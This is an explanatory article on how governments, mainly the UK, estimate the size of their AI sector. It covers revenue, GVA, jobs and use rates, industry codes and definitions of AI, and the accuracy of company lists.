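# How governments measure the size of their AI sector, and why the numbers mislead

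## What an estimate of the AI sector counts

Governments publish estimates of the size of their artificial intelligence (AI) sector, meaning the companies, or parts of companies, that make and sell AI products and services. Older industries such as steelmaking and hotels have codes in official classifications, so a statistics office can add up the firms listed under each code. The UK's classification has no code for AI, so researchers have to decide which firms belong.

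The UK's annual estimates begin with figures for 2022. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) estimated that in 2024 the sector had 5,862 companies, 86,139 jobs, £23.9 billion in revenue and £11.8 billion in gross value added (GVA), roughly the companies' own contribution to national output.

Britain's total of 5,862 AI firms includes 2,570 for which AI is only one part of a broader business. The London Stock Exchange Group, for example, is counted because it sells AI-powered analytics tools. The 86,139 jobs include people who do no AI work, because the researchers counted the whole staff of any firm whose main business is AI. The £23.9 billion in revenue includes sales to customers abroad, and 59% of the firms that answered a question about exports sold AI products or services to other countries. The £11.8 billion added to the economy is the contribution of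 firms that sell AI, and excludes whatever their customers gained by using it.

### The five quantities

Governments usually publish some combination of five figures: the number of firms, jobs, revenue, gross value added (GVA) and the rate of AI use. An imaginary company, Slatecheck, shows how they differ. It sells insurers subscriptions to software that finds broken roof tiles in drone photographs.

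Slatecheck and Google DeepMind each count as one firm, so the number of firms is mostly a count of very small businesses. Of the UK's 5,862 AI companies, 4,114 (70%) have fewer than ten staff, and together they earn 2% of the sector's revenue. The 320 large firms, about one in twenty, earn 85%. The number of firms could therefore rise or fall by a thousand with hardly any effect on revenue.

Statisticians normally count jobs as full-time equivalents, so two half-time posts count as one job. Slatecheck has ten full-time staff and four who work half the week, which makes 12 full-time equivalents and a headcount of 14. Full-time equivalents are easily mistaken for full-time staff. Computer Weekly, for example, reported the UK total as a number of "full-time employees", which for Slatecheck would be 10.

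Revenue, or turnover, is everything a company receives from sales. Slatecheck's subscriptions bring in £2 million a year, and the company pays £800,000 of that to suppliers for cloud computing, rent, drone pictures and the like.

Subtracting those purchases gives GVA, which is output minus the goods and services used up in making it. For Slatecheck that is £1.2 million. Wages are not subtracted, so the £1.2 million is what the company has left for its staff and its owners. The GVA of every producer in the country adds up to GDP, apart from taxes and subsidies on products, so GVA is the only one of the five that can properly be compared with the size of the economy. The ratio of GVA to revenue varies a lot with the kind of firm. The UK government's first *Artificial intelligence sector study*, which covers 2022, estimated that large AI companies generate 60p of GVA for every £1 of revenue,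 and smaller ones much less. A start-up that spends more on computing than it earns from customers has negative GVA, however good its product is.

The use rate is the share of businesses, or of workers, that a survey finds to be using AI. Slatecheck's manager drafts emails with a chatbot and so answers yes. The rate depends heavily on whether it counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function in the winter of 2025–26. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the figure to 32%, since large firms use AI more. Neither figure measures how much AI a firm uses, so a company with one chatbot subscription and a company that has rebuilt its claims department around AI both count as users.

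Even for the same sector in the same year, the growth rate depends heavily on the quantity measured. Between 2023 and 2024, the UK's AI jobs grew by 33%, its firms by 58%, its revenue by 68% and its GVA by 103%. These figures imply that GVA per job rose by roughly half, from about £90,000 to about £137,000. Productivity in an established group of firms very rarely rises that fast, so the group itself probably changed. According to the study, 165 large firms entered the count that year, partly because they had begun to mention AI more often when describing their products.

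### Producing AI and using it

The jobs, revenue and GVA totals cover producers, the firms that build or sell AI, while the use rate covers adopters, the firms that use AI built by others. Slatecheck is a producer, and the insurer that subscribes to its software is an adopter. The UK study leaves adopters out. If the insurer saves £5 million a year on roof inspections thanks to Slatecheck, the £11.8 billion includes Slatecheck's own £1.2 million but none of those savings.

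The line between producers and adopters is not always this clear. Many firms build a product on a language model rented from a company such as OpenAI, and the UK study treats them as producers if they sell the result as AI. A firm that uses the same model to help make an ordinary product is an adopter. The study's researchers acknowledged that the distinction "has become increasingly difficult to define" and collected more web data on each company to help classify it.

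The same department covers the two subjects in separate publications. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which commissioned the sector study, also published *AI Adoption Research*, for which interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses in spring 2025 to ask about their use of AI. DSIT's successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), released a new edition, *AI adoption survey 2026*, in October 2026. Someone who wants to know how far AI has spread through British business should start with that survey, not the sector study.

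A country can have a large AI sector and use little AI, or the reverse, because a few firms can make AI in one place and sell it everywhere. A small country with one very successful AI laboratory that exports everything it makes would appear to have an enormous AI sector, though its use rate might be close to zero. A neighbour that bought all its AI from abroad could have almost no AI sector even if every bank and hospital there used AI. The benefits would appear in the neighbour's statistics as better results in banking and health care.

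In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, warned that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) contrasted this with Britain developing its own technology. The sector totals are only partly useful for judging the risk, because they count activity in Britain regardless of who owns it. Of the 5,862 companies counted, 936 have their headquarters in another country, more than half of those in the United States.

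The United States has roughly the reverse pattern. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the companies making AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But most American firms use AI little or not at all.

AI adoption probably matters more to the economy as a whole than the AI sector does. In Spencer and Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written question and answer in the UK Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan gave £120 billion as the government's central estimate of what adoption could add to UK GVA in 2030. That is about ten times the £11.8 billion that the AI sector produced in 2024. The comparison is rough because the £120 billion is a forecast, and Narayan called the estimates "hugely uncertain", with a range of £55 billion to £140 billion.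 Even the low estimate is more than four times the size of the sector, so most of the gain that the government hopes for would come from firms the sector study does not cover.

Vipin Arora, director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that calculates GDP, distinguishes the production and use of AI from its impact on workers, productivity and the economy (Arora 2026). Neither a sector total nor a use rate measures impact. For example, a firm may use AI every day without benefiting from it.

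### Three ways of counting

A ministry can estimate the size of its country's AI sector by paying a contractor to build a list of companies. In February 2025, DSIT commissioned the consultancy Perspective Economics and several partners to produce the 2024 figures this way. The contractors used language models to search company websites and other sources for firms that sell AI, then matched the firms to their official accounts. They classed a firm as dedicated if AI was its main source of revenue, and counted all of its activity. They classed the rest as diversified and counted only an estimated share of their activity. Such a list gives the number of firms, jobs, revenue and GVA, and these totals depend on which firms are included. Because the list names companies, the contractors can also sort it by region, size or product.

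A statistics office can also separate AI out of the national accounts, the tables from which it calculates GDP. It starts from the supply and use tables, which record which industries make each product and who buys it. Statisticians pick out the products that belong to a theme, whichever industry makes them, and total them in a satellite account, a separate set of statistics that stays consistent with GDP. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) describe how BEA has done this for other themes, including the marine economy, which came to 1.8% of American GDP in 2022, and the digital economy, which came to 10.0%. Because these totals are consistent with GDP, they can properly be stated as a share of it, unlike a total from a contractor's list. AI is harder to separate out, and the work is at an early stage. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, which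 the Office for National Statistics last revised in September 2026, is a plan for such an account (a thematic account is the same thing as a satellite account). It names the products that seem relevant to AI and lists the problems still to solve. In the United States, Arora promised experimental figures on the size of the AI economy before the end of 2026, and in the autumn BEA's website still listed them as planned. The page calls AI "super intelligence", as US executive agencies have had to do since a presidential order of 29 September 2026, but does not mean AI beyond human ability.

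The remaining method is to survey businesses, which the U.S. Census Bureau does every two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that each round goes to 200,000 of a total of 1.2 million businesses, and any one business answers only every twelve weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) gives a national AI use rate of 19.8% at the start of May 2026. In Britain, the ONS found that the rate among businesses with ten or more employees rose from around 12% in late 2023 to around 35%. The two countries' rates can't be compared directly because only the British figure excludes the smallest firms. Surveys are quick and reach adopters that a company list leaves out, but they produce a percentage of firms, which can't be converted into pounds or dollars without a good deal of guessing.

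### The steps of an estimate

A published total depends on a series of decisions, each of which could change how much Slatecheck adds to it. The first is how to define AI. A definition that covered only chatbots and image generators would exclude software for spotting broken tiles, and there is no industry code that settles the question.

The researchers then build their list, and they will find Slatecheck only if its website describes the product in terms they recognise. If the company also runs a roofing crew, they have to estimate how much of its revenue, and how many of its fourteen people, to attribute to AI. Then they add up the firms' figures. If Slatecheck buys £500,000 of computing from another company on the list, the same £500,000 is in the revenue of both.

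The national accounts avoid that problem, but they group Slatecheck's sales with those of other software firms, so someone has to separate them out. A survey needs no list, but its result depends on how Slatecheck's manager understands the word "use".

People then compare the totals across years and countries. Slatecheck might enter the total one year because it rewrote its website, with no new product or customers, and a ministry in another country might never have counted it. Ministers cite the totals when they decide what to fund, and forecasters extend the year-to-year growth into the 2030s, including any errors from the earlier steps.

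## Definitions of AI and industry codes

Like Britain's industry codes, three international classification systems have no code for AI. The United Nations maintains the International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC). The European Union has its own version, NACE, which countries in the European Economic Area must use for all statistics by economic activity, according to Eurostat's *NACE Rev. 2.1 Manual and Guidelines*. Canada, Mexico and the United States share a separate system, NAICS.

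### How a business gets its code

European statisticians give each business one code, for its principal activity, which is normally the one that contributes most to its value added. Suppose that Slatecheck, the imaginary maker of roof-inspection software, also ran a roofing crew. If the software contributed £1.2 million a year and the crew £1.3 million, statisticians would count the whole £2.5 million as construction. If the software's contribution rose slightly above the crew's, they would count the whole amount under the software industry instead.

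A firm with three or more activities may get a code that doesn't match its largest one. Statisticians start with the broadest categories, choose the one with the most value added, and then repeat the choice at each narrower level within it. A firm might get 40% of its value added from roofing, 35% from writing software and 25% from hosting other companies' data. The computing section's 60% exceeds construction's 40%, so the firm is coded under programming, the larger of its two computing activities.

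NAICS codes apply to establishments, which are roughly individual workplaces, so a large company can have several. Statistics Canada groups establishments with similar inputs, skills and production processes (*Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0*, 2026). A code therefore depends on how an establishment makes things as well as on what it sells. The agency warns that putting a large, complex company in a single sector misrepresents what it does.

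Rules like these scatter AI companies across industry codes because the companies have no production process in common. A chip designer employs electronic engineers, a data centre consists mostly of buildings, servers and electricity, and a consultancy needs little except staff and laptops. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) found that the usual definitions of AI cover parts of three sectors in the American statistics: manufacturing (chips), information (software publishing), and professional and business services (research, and computer and data services). In all three, the categories that contain AI also contain unrelated products.

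### What the newest classifications do about AI

The UN settled the structure of ISIC's fifth revision just before the boom in generative AI. A committee of experts approved the draft in October 2022 (UN Statistics Division, 2022), a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC) Rev 5*, by the committee's chair, Hancock, lists the changes. Telecommunications, programming and computing infrastructure now share a section of their own. Video game development has its own class, 6211, and all other programming goes into 6219. There are classes for computer consultancy (6222), for computing infrastructure and data processing (6310) and for web search portals (6390), but none for AI.

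A company that writes AI software to order belongs in 6219, along with the makers of payroll systems and booking sites. If it publishes a finished product, it belongs under software publishing, which is in a different section, and if it mainly does research, under scientific research. The UN Statistics Division similarly split cybersecurity among software development, programming, consultancy and incident management.

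NACE Rev. 2.1, the new European version, follows ISIC closely. None of the class titles listed in its regulation mentions AI (European Union, 2025), and the regulation allows some statistics to switch to the new codes as late as 2030. Eurostat's *NACE Rev. 2.1* introduces an online index of detailed activities, which the agency revises regularly and could use to tell statisticians where a new kind of AI business belongs. Statisticians would then classify such businesses consistently, but they still couldn't count them separately, because the businesses would share a class with others.

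NAICS is near the end of its five-yearly revision. Canada will add six industries in January 2027, including electric vehicle batteries, short-term rentals and workforce accommodation. Subsector 518, which covers data centres, came up for review because of their growing role in AI and cloud computing. Statistics Canada postponed the question to the next revision because Canadian research on it was only beginning and the three NAICS countries had not discussed it together. Few people seem to have asked for a separate AI industry. Statistics Canada's *What We Heard Report* names several industries that people thought were missing, including renewable energy and social media influencers, but not AI.

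The proposed changes to US industry codes also do not address AI. The US government asked for comments on them on 13 July 2026, according to API Evangelist, a website about technical standards. *Take Action*, a campaign page by the U.S. Women's Chamber of Commerce, lists the 48 codes affected. The government would merge 46 of them and split two, the code for streaming services and social networks and the code for miscellaneous consumer rentals. The codes for software publishing, programming and data processing are not on the list.

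On the current revision cycle, a NAICS code for AI could not appear before 2032, and figures for it would take several more years. The U.S. Census Bureau expects almost all of its programmes to use the 2022 codes by the end of 2027, and a survey of freight shipments to follow in 2030 (*The Census Bureau’s Implementation of the 2022 North American Industry Classification System*). If a 2032 code took as long, most American statistics would show an AI industry by 2037 and the slowest by 2040.

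### Five official definitions

Without an industry code for AI, the measured size of the sector depends on how AI is defined. Highfill and colleagues collected four definitions in official use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The US Census Bureau defines AI as computer systems and software that can do tasks "normally requiring human intelligence". The US standards agency, NIST, includes software or hardware that can learn to solve complex problems, make predictions or carry out tasks that need human-like perception, thought or physical action. The US Patent and Trademark Office lists eight component technologies, including machine learning, vision, speech and AI hardware, and treats anything made of one or more of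 them as AI.

*Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, by the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, compares several definitions of AI. Eurostat's begins with a list of technologies, such as text mining and speech recognition. To count as AI, a system must use these technologies to predict, recommend or decide the best action towards a goal, with some degree of autonomy.

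All five definitions count a chatbot as AI, but they differ on simpler products, such as a screen that shows a shop manager last week's sales by region. The Census Bureau lists "data analytics" as a type of AI, so a business could reasonably count the screen as AI. Eurostat's examples include data analysis only when it relies on machine learning, which would exclude the screen. The OECD's definition, on an ordinary reading, would also exclude it, because adding up sales involves no inference.

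Rule-based systems are harder to classify. A lender's program might approve or reject applications using 2,000 rules that its loan officers wrote by hand. Lending decisions normally take human judgment, and the Census Bureau's list includes decision-making systems, so the program is AI by that definition. The Patent Office's list includes "knowledge processing", a field that produced such programs long before machine learning became dominant. NIST's wording is ambiguous. If "can learn to" applies only to solving complex problems, any program that makes predictions qualifies, but if it applies to the whole sentence, programs that rely on hand-written rules don't.

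The OECD has changed its definition. The 2019 version covered any machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which easily includes the lender's program. The current version, adopted in November 2023, depends on whether the system "infers", and people can disagree about whether applying 2,000 fixed rules is inference. The UK sector study begins by describing AI as a technology capable of tasks that typically require human-like intelligence, a third and much looser wording that it attributes to the OECD. It then sorts companies with its own taxonomy, so the description probably has little effect on the totals.

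Definitions that refer to human intelligence also become harder to apply as software improves. Reading a printed page aloud used to require a person, and now a phone can do it. Either the phone's reader stops counting as AI once people get used to it, or the definition covers more ordinary software every year.

Definitions also differ on whether AI includes hardware. NIST and the Patent Office include it. Eurostat accepts AI inside a device, such as a warehouse robot, which is different from counting the chips that AI runs on. The Working Group advising on the System of National Accounts 2025, the international rules for calculating GDP, acknowledged an argument for including hardware but preferred to limit AI to software for practical reasons. One of its examples is a farmer who buys a self-driving tractor at a single price, and nobody can say how much of that price is for the AI.

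### Building AI and using it

All of these definitions describe a technology, but statisticians have to decide which companies to count. A company can design AI, sell it, install it, rent out the computers it runs on or just use it. The UK government's study counts businesses that create AI infrastructure, develop AI products or provide AI services, but not those that only use AI.

Companies that build on someone else's model are harder to classify. Suppose Slatecheck trained its own model on a million photographs of roofs, which clearly makes it a producer. A competitor rents a general image model and sends it each photograph with a page of instructions. Its customers receive much the same report, and the study would count the competitor too. A surveyor then pastes photographs into a chatbot, checks the answers and sells an ordinary roof inspection. The surveyor is an adopter, although both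 businesses use a rented model and some instructions to produce a report about a roof. With perhaps a day's work, the surveyor could put the instructions behind a web page where customers upload their own photographs, and the business would then count as an AI company.

The study defines a dedicated company as one whose main source of revenue is a "proprietary" AI product or service. This doesn't settle such cases. The competitor owns its instructions and website but not the model that analyzes the roofs, and "proprietary" could refer to the model or to the parts the competitor owns. The researchers collected more web data to help decide borderline cases. They also tightened the criteria for inclusion because so many businesses had started to mention AI in their marketing.

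Highfill and colleagues give the example of an ordinary software firm that pays $25 for an AI code generator and uses it to write custom software, which it sells for $100. National accountants credit $25 of value added to the AI provider and $75 to the software firm. If the finished software contains no AI, the firm is an adopter by the UK's test. Highfill and colleagues add that the $25 does not measure what the AI contributed, since any gain in productivity shows up in the software firm's profits, where no one can identify it.

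### Six firms and four definitions

Six invented firms show how much the choice of definition affects a count:

- A chip designer sells processors made for AI.
- A data centre rents computing power to AI companies.
- A model developer trains a language model and sells access to it.
- An app company sells lawyers a program that summarises contracts, using a language model that it rents.
- A bank has 300 people who build its fraud-detection models, and it sells no AI.
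- A consultancy helps hospitals choose and install AI systems that other companies made.

Most official definitions of AI don't mention firms, so each row of the table combines a definition with a rule for what a firm must do to count as an AI firm. The UK rule comes from the study itself, and the other three are plausible ways of applying the definitions' wording.

| Definition and rule | Chip designer | Data centre | Model developer | App company | Bank | Consultancy | Count |
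|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government: sells AI products, services or infrastructure | in | in | in | in | out | in | 5 |
| US Patent Office: develops any of the eight technologies, for sale or for itself | in | out | in | in | in | out | 4 |
| Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts: writes AI software, for sale or for itself | out | out | in | in | in | out | 3 |
| NIST, read strictly: builds and sells technology that itself learns | out | out | in | out | out | out | 1 |

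Depending on the definition, the AI sector includes five, four, three or one of the same six firms, and only the model developer is in every row. Small changes to the rules would also change these counts. If the NIST row included technology that a firm builds for its own use, adding the bank would bring the count to two. The UK first added data centres to its taxonomy for the 2024 study, and under an earlier version the first row would probably have had four firms.

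The bank is the hardest of the six to classify. It may well employ more AI specialists than the app company and the consultancy combined, but the UK study excludes it because it doesn't sell its specialists' work. National accountants treat software that a company writes for its own use as an investment, so a statistics office that starts from the accounts would want to include the bank's models.

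Existing industry codes do not help much with these firms either. The bank is coded under banking, the data centre under 6310 and the consultancy probably under 6222. The app company might be in 6219 or in software publishing, the model developer in either of those or in research, and the chip designer in manufacturing or elsewhere. An analyst who counted every firm in ISIC's division for programming and consultancy would include between one and three of the six, along with every ordinary software firm in the country.

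### The case for an AI code

An official code would let statistics offices publish AI figures every year from the surveys they already run, without paying a contractor to compile a list. It would also make the figures for different countries easier to compare.

The usual objection to an industry code for AI is that AI is a technology used in many industries, not an industry itself. This is a stronger objection to a code that includes adopters, which would eventually cover most of the economy, than to a code for producers. Almost every business uses electricity, yet Canada is still adding codes for generating it from sunlight, wind and biomass. The American version of NAICS also has separate codes for research in biotechnology and nanotechnology.

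Statistics Canada's tests are a more serious obstacle. The firms in a category should resemble one another, and the category must be large enough for the agency to collect and publish reliable figures. A broad AI code would fail the first test because it would group chip designers with consultancies. A narrow code for companies that train large models might pass it, because those companies share an unusual production process with enormous spending on computing. But most countries have very few of them. Figures for an industry of three firms would reveal each firm's business to the other two, and statistics offices avoid publishing categories that compromise confidentiality. Statistics Canada also disregards the perceived importance of an industry and the number of people who ask for a code.

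Codes also have legal consequences, so new ones are contentious. American agencies use NAICS codes to decide which companies count as small businesses and which industries can have contracts reserved for women-owned firms. The U.S. Women's Chamber of Commerce objects to the planned split of two codes because, it says, they are on the list for reserved contracts and their replacements would not be. Splitting AI out of the programming codes would cause similar disputes.

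Even a well-designed industry code for AI would miss most of the revenue in the UK study, because codes classify firms by their main activity. Dedicated companies, whose main revenue comes from AI, are 56% of the firms in the 2024 study but earned only £4.9 billion of the £23.9 billion in revenue. A code would capture roughly that fifth. Diversified companies earned the rest and would keep their existing codes, except where one ran its AI work from a separate establishment or subsidiary. Measured growth would also be much slower. Between 2023 and 2024, revenue rose by 9% at dedicated companies and by 68% across the whole sector, with diversified companies accounting for £9.3 billion of the £9.7 billion increase.

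Product codes would suit AI better than industry codes because they classify what a firm sells rather than its main activity. If an online retailer also sold AI services, it would keep its retail industry code, and statisticians could still add its AI sales to the AI total. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts recommended updating both the product and the industry classifications so that AI could appear as a separate kind of asset throughout the national accounts. The group examined version 2.1 of the UN's product classification (CPC), which refers to packaged software, software licences and IT consultancy but not to artificial intelligence. The tables behind US GDP also have no separate entry for AI, although they are detailed enough to list three types of powered circular saw blade.

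Product codes depend on businesses being able to report their AI sales separately, which a software company with AI in every product might find difficult. They also take years to agree on. Adding questions to an existing survey would be quicker, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) asked the Census Bureau to do this for investment in AI. The answers would show how much American businesses spend on AI, including foreign AI, but not how much of it American companies produce.

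## Building a list of AI companies

Most of the UK's figures for its AI sector are based on a list of companies, which Perspective Economics and its partners have compiled three times, for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The UK government's web page for the series describes figures up to 2025, but the latest published figures seem to be for 2024.

### From 3,421 names to 3,170

According to the methodological appendix to DSIT's *AI Sector Study* for 2022, the researchers started with a list of 3,421 possible AI companies. Most came from glass.ai, whose software reads business websites, news and social media on a large scale. Just under a third came from commercial databases such as Beauhurst, which follows fast-growing British companies and the money they raise, and Lightcast, which collects job adverts.

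The researchers then used glass.ai's language models and workshops with people from universities, industry and government to draw up 217 keywords and categories. They used these to filter the 3,421 companies and kept 3,170. To stay on the list, a company also had to be registered and active in the UK.

Next they matched the names to Companies House, the official register, which gave them each company's number, address and date of incorporation. A commercial database of company accounts supplied revenue and staff numbers where it had them. Matching is hard because Slatecheck, for example, might be the trading name of Tile Analytics Ltd, which belongs to a holding company with a similar name. The researchers could record the wrong company's accounts, or include both companies and count one business twice.

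Even a correct match often provides little financial data, because British law lets small companies keep their profit and loss accounts private. In *Code, Capital, and Clusters*, Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath (2026) compiled a similar list of 4,392 British AI organisations but could find both revenue and staff numbers for only 529 of them.

The filter removed 251 companies, or 7% of the long list. Nearly all of the selection happened earlier, when glass.ai and the databases picked out roughly one in 600 of Britain's two million or so companies. The low rejection rate could mean that the long list was already accurate or that the filter was too loose. Glass.ai's language models helped produce both the keywords and the names, so the filter probably repeated some of the search's mistakes. The filter could also only remove companies, so if glass.ai and the databases had all missed Slatecheck, no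 later step would have added it.

### What changed by 2024

For the 2023 list, the researchers began using large language models to label what each company does, according to DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* (2024). The models gave almost 7,500 labels to 3,713 companies, about two each. For 2024 the researchers revised the taxonomy into eight broad areas with 41 finer labels, and the average company received more than seven, partly because there were more labels to give and partly because glass.ai had collected more text about each company.

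A company gets a technology label if its web data shows that it develops or applies that technology, so the labels are only as accurate as the data. The 2024 edition labels 36% of the companies "model training" and 1% "frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. Thousands of British firms build on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and many of them could fairly claim to apply a frontier model, so the 1% probably reflects how companies describe themselves on their websites more than the technology they use.

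The researchers also tightened the criteria for inclusion in 2024, and the UK government's report refers readers to a separate methodology note for the details. The list still grew by more than half, although stricter criteria on their own should have shortened it.

### False positives and false negatives

A list of AI companies can include firms that don't belong on it (false positives), such as a roofing firm that put "AI-powered" on its home page but does everything by hand, and it can miss firms that do belong (false negatives). Precision is the share of listed companies that are genuine AI companies, and recall is the share of genuine AI companies that are listed. Suppose Britain has 5,000 AI companies, and a list has 4,600 names, of which 4,050 are genuine. The list's precision is 88% (4,050 out of 4,600) and its recall is 81% (4,050 out of 5,000).

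AI companies are rare, so high precision is hard to achieve. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector* (2026) counts 107,082 companies in that sector and puts them at 5.2% of all UK companies, which implies a total of about 2.06 million. A program that read about every one of them and mislabelled one in a thousand ordinary companies as AI would add some 2,060 false positives, equal to more than a third of the 5,862 companies on the 2024 list.

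If the same program recognised 90% of the 5,000 genuine AI companies, it would list about 6,560 companies, of which 69% would be genuine. To raise that share to 95%, it could misclassify only about one in 8,700 ordinary companies. Very few classifiers are that reliable, and many companies have hardly any text to classify.

The UK researchers avoid most of this problem by not examining most companies. The table compares a full scan with a search that first narrows the list to 10,000 companies whose websites mention AI. All the numbers except the total number of companies are invented.

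| | Full scan | Narrow first, then classify |
|---|---|---|
| Companies classified | 2,060,000 | 10,000 |
| Genuine AI companies among them | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Genuine companies the program recognises (90%) | 4,500 | 4,050 |
| Error rate on ordinary companies | 0.1% | 10% |
| False positives | 2,055 | 550 |
| Length of the list | 6,555 | 4,600 |
| Precision | 69% | 88% |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |

The error rate is a hundred times higher in the narrowed search because the easy cases have been removed. A program will rarely mistake a bakery for an AI company, but every company left in the narrowed search mentions AI, including resellers and roofers with AI in their slogans. Precision still improves a great deal because so few ordinary companies are left to misclassify. However, the narrowing also removes 500 genuine AI companies before anyone examines them.

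Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in the total. The narrowed search wrongly includes 550 companies and misses 950 genuine ones, so its count of 4,600 is only 8% too low, although it leaves out about a fifth of the genuine companies. Anyone who uses the list to invite firms to a grant scheme or to compare regions needs the names to be right as well as the total.

The revenue total is more sensitive to mistakes in the list. On the 2024 list, large companies have about £64 million of AI revenue on average, and companies with fewer than ten staff have about £120,000, so wrongly including one large company adds as much revenue as including about 500 of the smallest. It makes sense to check the 320 large companies first, because a few days of work could verify most of the revenue, and to check the 4,114 smallest last.

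Whether a large company belongs on the list can depend on the definition of AI. Fujitsu joined the list in 2024 for its data analytics services, which would probably count as AI under the US Census Bureau's definition but would count under Eurostat's only if they used machine learning.

### How accurate is the UK list?

The first study's appendix gives a margin of error of three to six percentage points. This margin measures chance variation in a survey of 250 of the listed companies, not the accuracy of the list, and it would be much the same if half the list were wrong.

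Precision is fairly easy to measure. A researcher could draw 200 names at random from the list and investigate each one, asking for a product demonstration if necessary. If 180 turned out to be genuine AI companies, precision would be about 90%, give or take four percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure because the missing companies are scattered among two million others. If the list missed 1,000 AI companies, a random check of 2,000 unlisted companies would find only one of them on average.

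Changes to the list give some indirect evidence of its precision. A third of the companies on the 2022 list (1,054 of 3,170) were no longer on it in 2024. In the data that Ashraf and colleagues compiled, a little over 2% of AI organisations dissolved each year in 2023 and 2024, which would account for roughly 140 of the departures. The remaining 900 or so must have merged, moved to a new registration, stopped selling AI or failed the stricter 2024 criteria, but the published figures don't separate these cases. If most of them failed the criteria, roughly a quarter of the 2022 list would not have qualified under the 2024 rules.

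### Companies the search misses

Glass.ai reads the web, so it gets little information about a company that has no website, or only a single page with a logo and an email address. This is often true of new companies that want to keep a product secret. Some of the databases would pick up such a company when it raised money or advertised a job, but one that is funded by its founders' savings and hires friends could go undetected for years.

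Other companies have full websites but don't use the expected words. The UK government's first study found that descriptions of AI work online were often generic, partly because companies didn't want to reveal too much. Of 1,607 dedicated companies that made AI products or infrastructure, 64% gave nothing more specific than "machine learning" or AI software as the basis of their business. A search has to include such general terms, but they also bring in more companies that don't belong. Ashraf and colleagues analysed the keywords of 3,143 active organisations and found "machine learning" for 2,773 and "artificial intelligence" for 2,260, so a search for "artificial intelligence" alone would have missed more than a quarter.

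New companies also take time to appear in these lists. A company is on the register from its first day, but it may not have a useful website for a year, and private companies have up to 21 months to file their first accounts. The 2023 edition found a little over 100 AI companies that had registered that year, while the 2024 edition found about 650 for the same year. The 2023 list therefore missed more than 500 companies that were already on the register, although some of them may not yet have been selling AI. The researchers warn that their figure for registrations in 2024 is probably too low for the same reason.

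Closures distort the record in the other direction, because companies that close drop off the government's list and the registration figures cover only companies still on it. A company that registered in 2018 and failed in 2023 is missing from the 2018 total. This makes registrations in earlier years look lower than they were, while the delay in finding new companies does the same for the last year or two. The effect is not trivial, since 478 of the 4,392 organisations in the data from Ashraf and colleagues had dissolved by the end of 2024. In technology, half of those that closed did so within about four years.

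The researchers also leave out AI teams inside companies that sell no AI, such as a bank's fraud-detection staff. The first study did so partly to avoid double counting. Without these teams, the list can't be used to estimate reliably how many AI specialists work in Britain or which cities they work in.

One investor told the researchers that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of companies in the North now met the criteria for the investor's fund. The 2024 list has roughly 1,500 companies outside London, the South East and the East of England. If there were thousands in the North alone, the list would be missing many of them, but the investor was speaking loosely and may have been applying wider criteria.

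### Companies that exaggerate their AI

A company that overstates its use of AI may attract investors and customers, and the claim is easy to put on a website. People in the industry call this "AI washing". One investor in the 2024 study gave the example of companies in "back-bedrooms" that put together mental health apps with a bit of generative AI. Another said their fund avoided companies that had "bolted on" generative AI and looked for ones with their own data. These remarks show that investors have come across the problem, but not how common it is.

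Company names give a rough idea of how attractive the AI label is. LegalVision, a law firm, counted 3,183 "AI" companies registered in the UK in the first nine months of 2026, and another 250 existing firms that had rebranded (Ingham, 2026). The count appears to be based on company names. If a list-maker accepted names at face value, these registrations would add more than half as many companies as the whole 2024 list contains. Many of these companies will never trade. Some of the 250 rebranded firms may have changed their business, but you can't tell which from the new names alone.

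The 2023 edition contains a more useful check, a survey of companies on its own list. The researchers had classed 59% of the companies as dedicated, meaning that AI was their main source of revenue, but only 39% of survey respondents said that AI was the main driver of their products and services. About a third had AI products on the market or in routine use, and 18% had AI products not yet on the market. The survey question is worded differently from the definition of "dedicated", and the 297 respondents may not be typical, so the whole 20-point gap can't be attributed to exaggeration. Still, the gap is much larger than the survey's margin of error, and it suggests that company descriptions make AI sound more central than the companies themselves do when asked directly.

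Better language models solve only part of this problem. Suppose two companies with nearly identical websites sell roof reports. Slatecheck's software finds the broken tiles, and its rival pays people to look at the photographs. Even a very good model would label both as AI companies, because neither site contains the evidence that separates them. Asking for more technical detail would catch lazy claims, but a chatbot can now write a convincing page of it in a minute. Staff are harder to fake, so a supposed AI developer that employs no engineers and has never advertised for one deserves a closer look. The UK researchers already use data on AI staff, along with a manual review of company descriptions, to separate dedicated companies from diversified ones.

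Some companies that do sell AI also exaggerate how much they sell. The 2024 study acknowledges that part of the revenue growth at diversified companies comes from relabelling software development and data analytics as AI. Such companies may belong on the list, but too much of their business can be counted as AI.

### A second list

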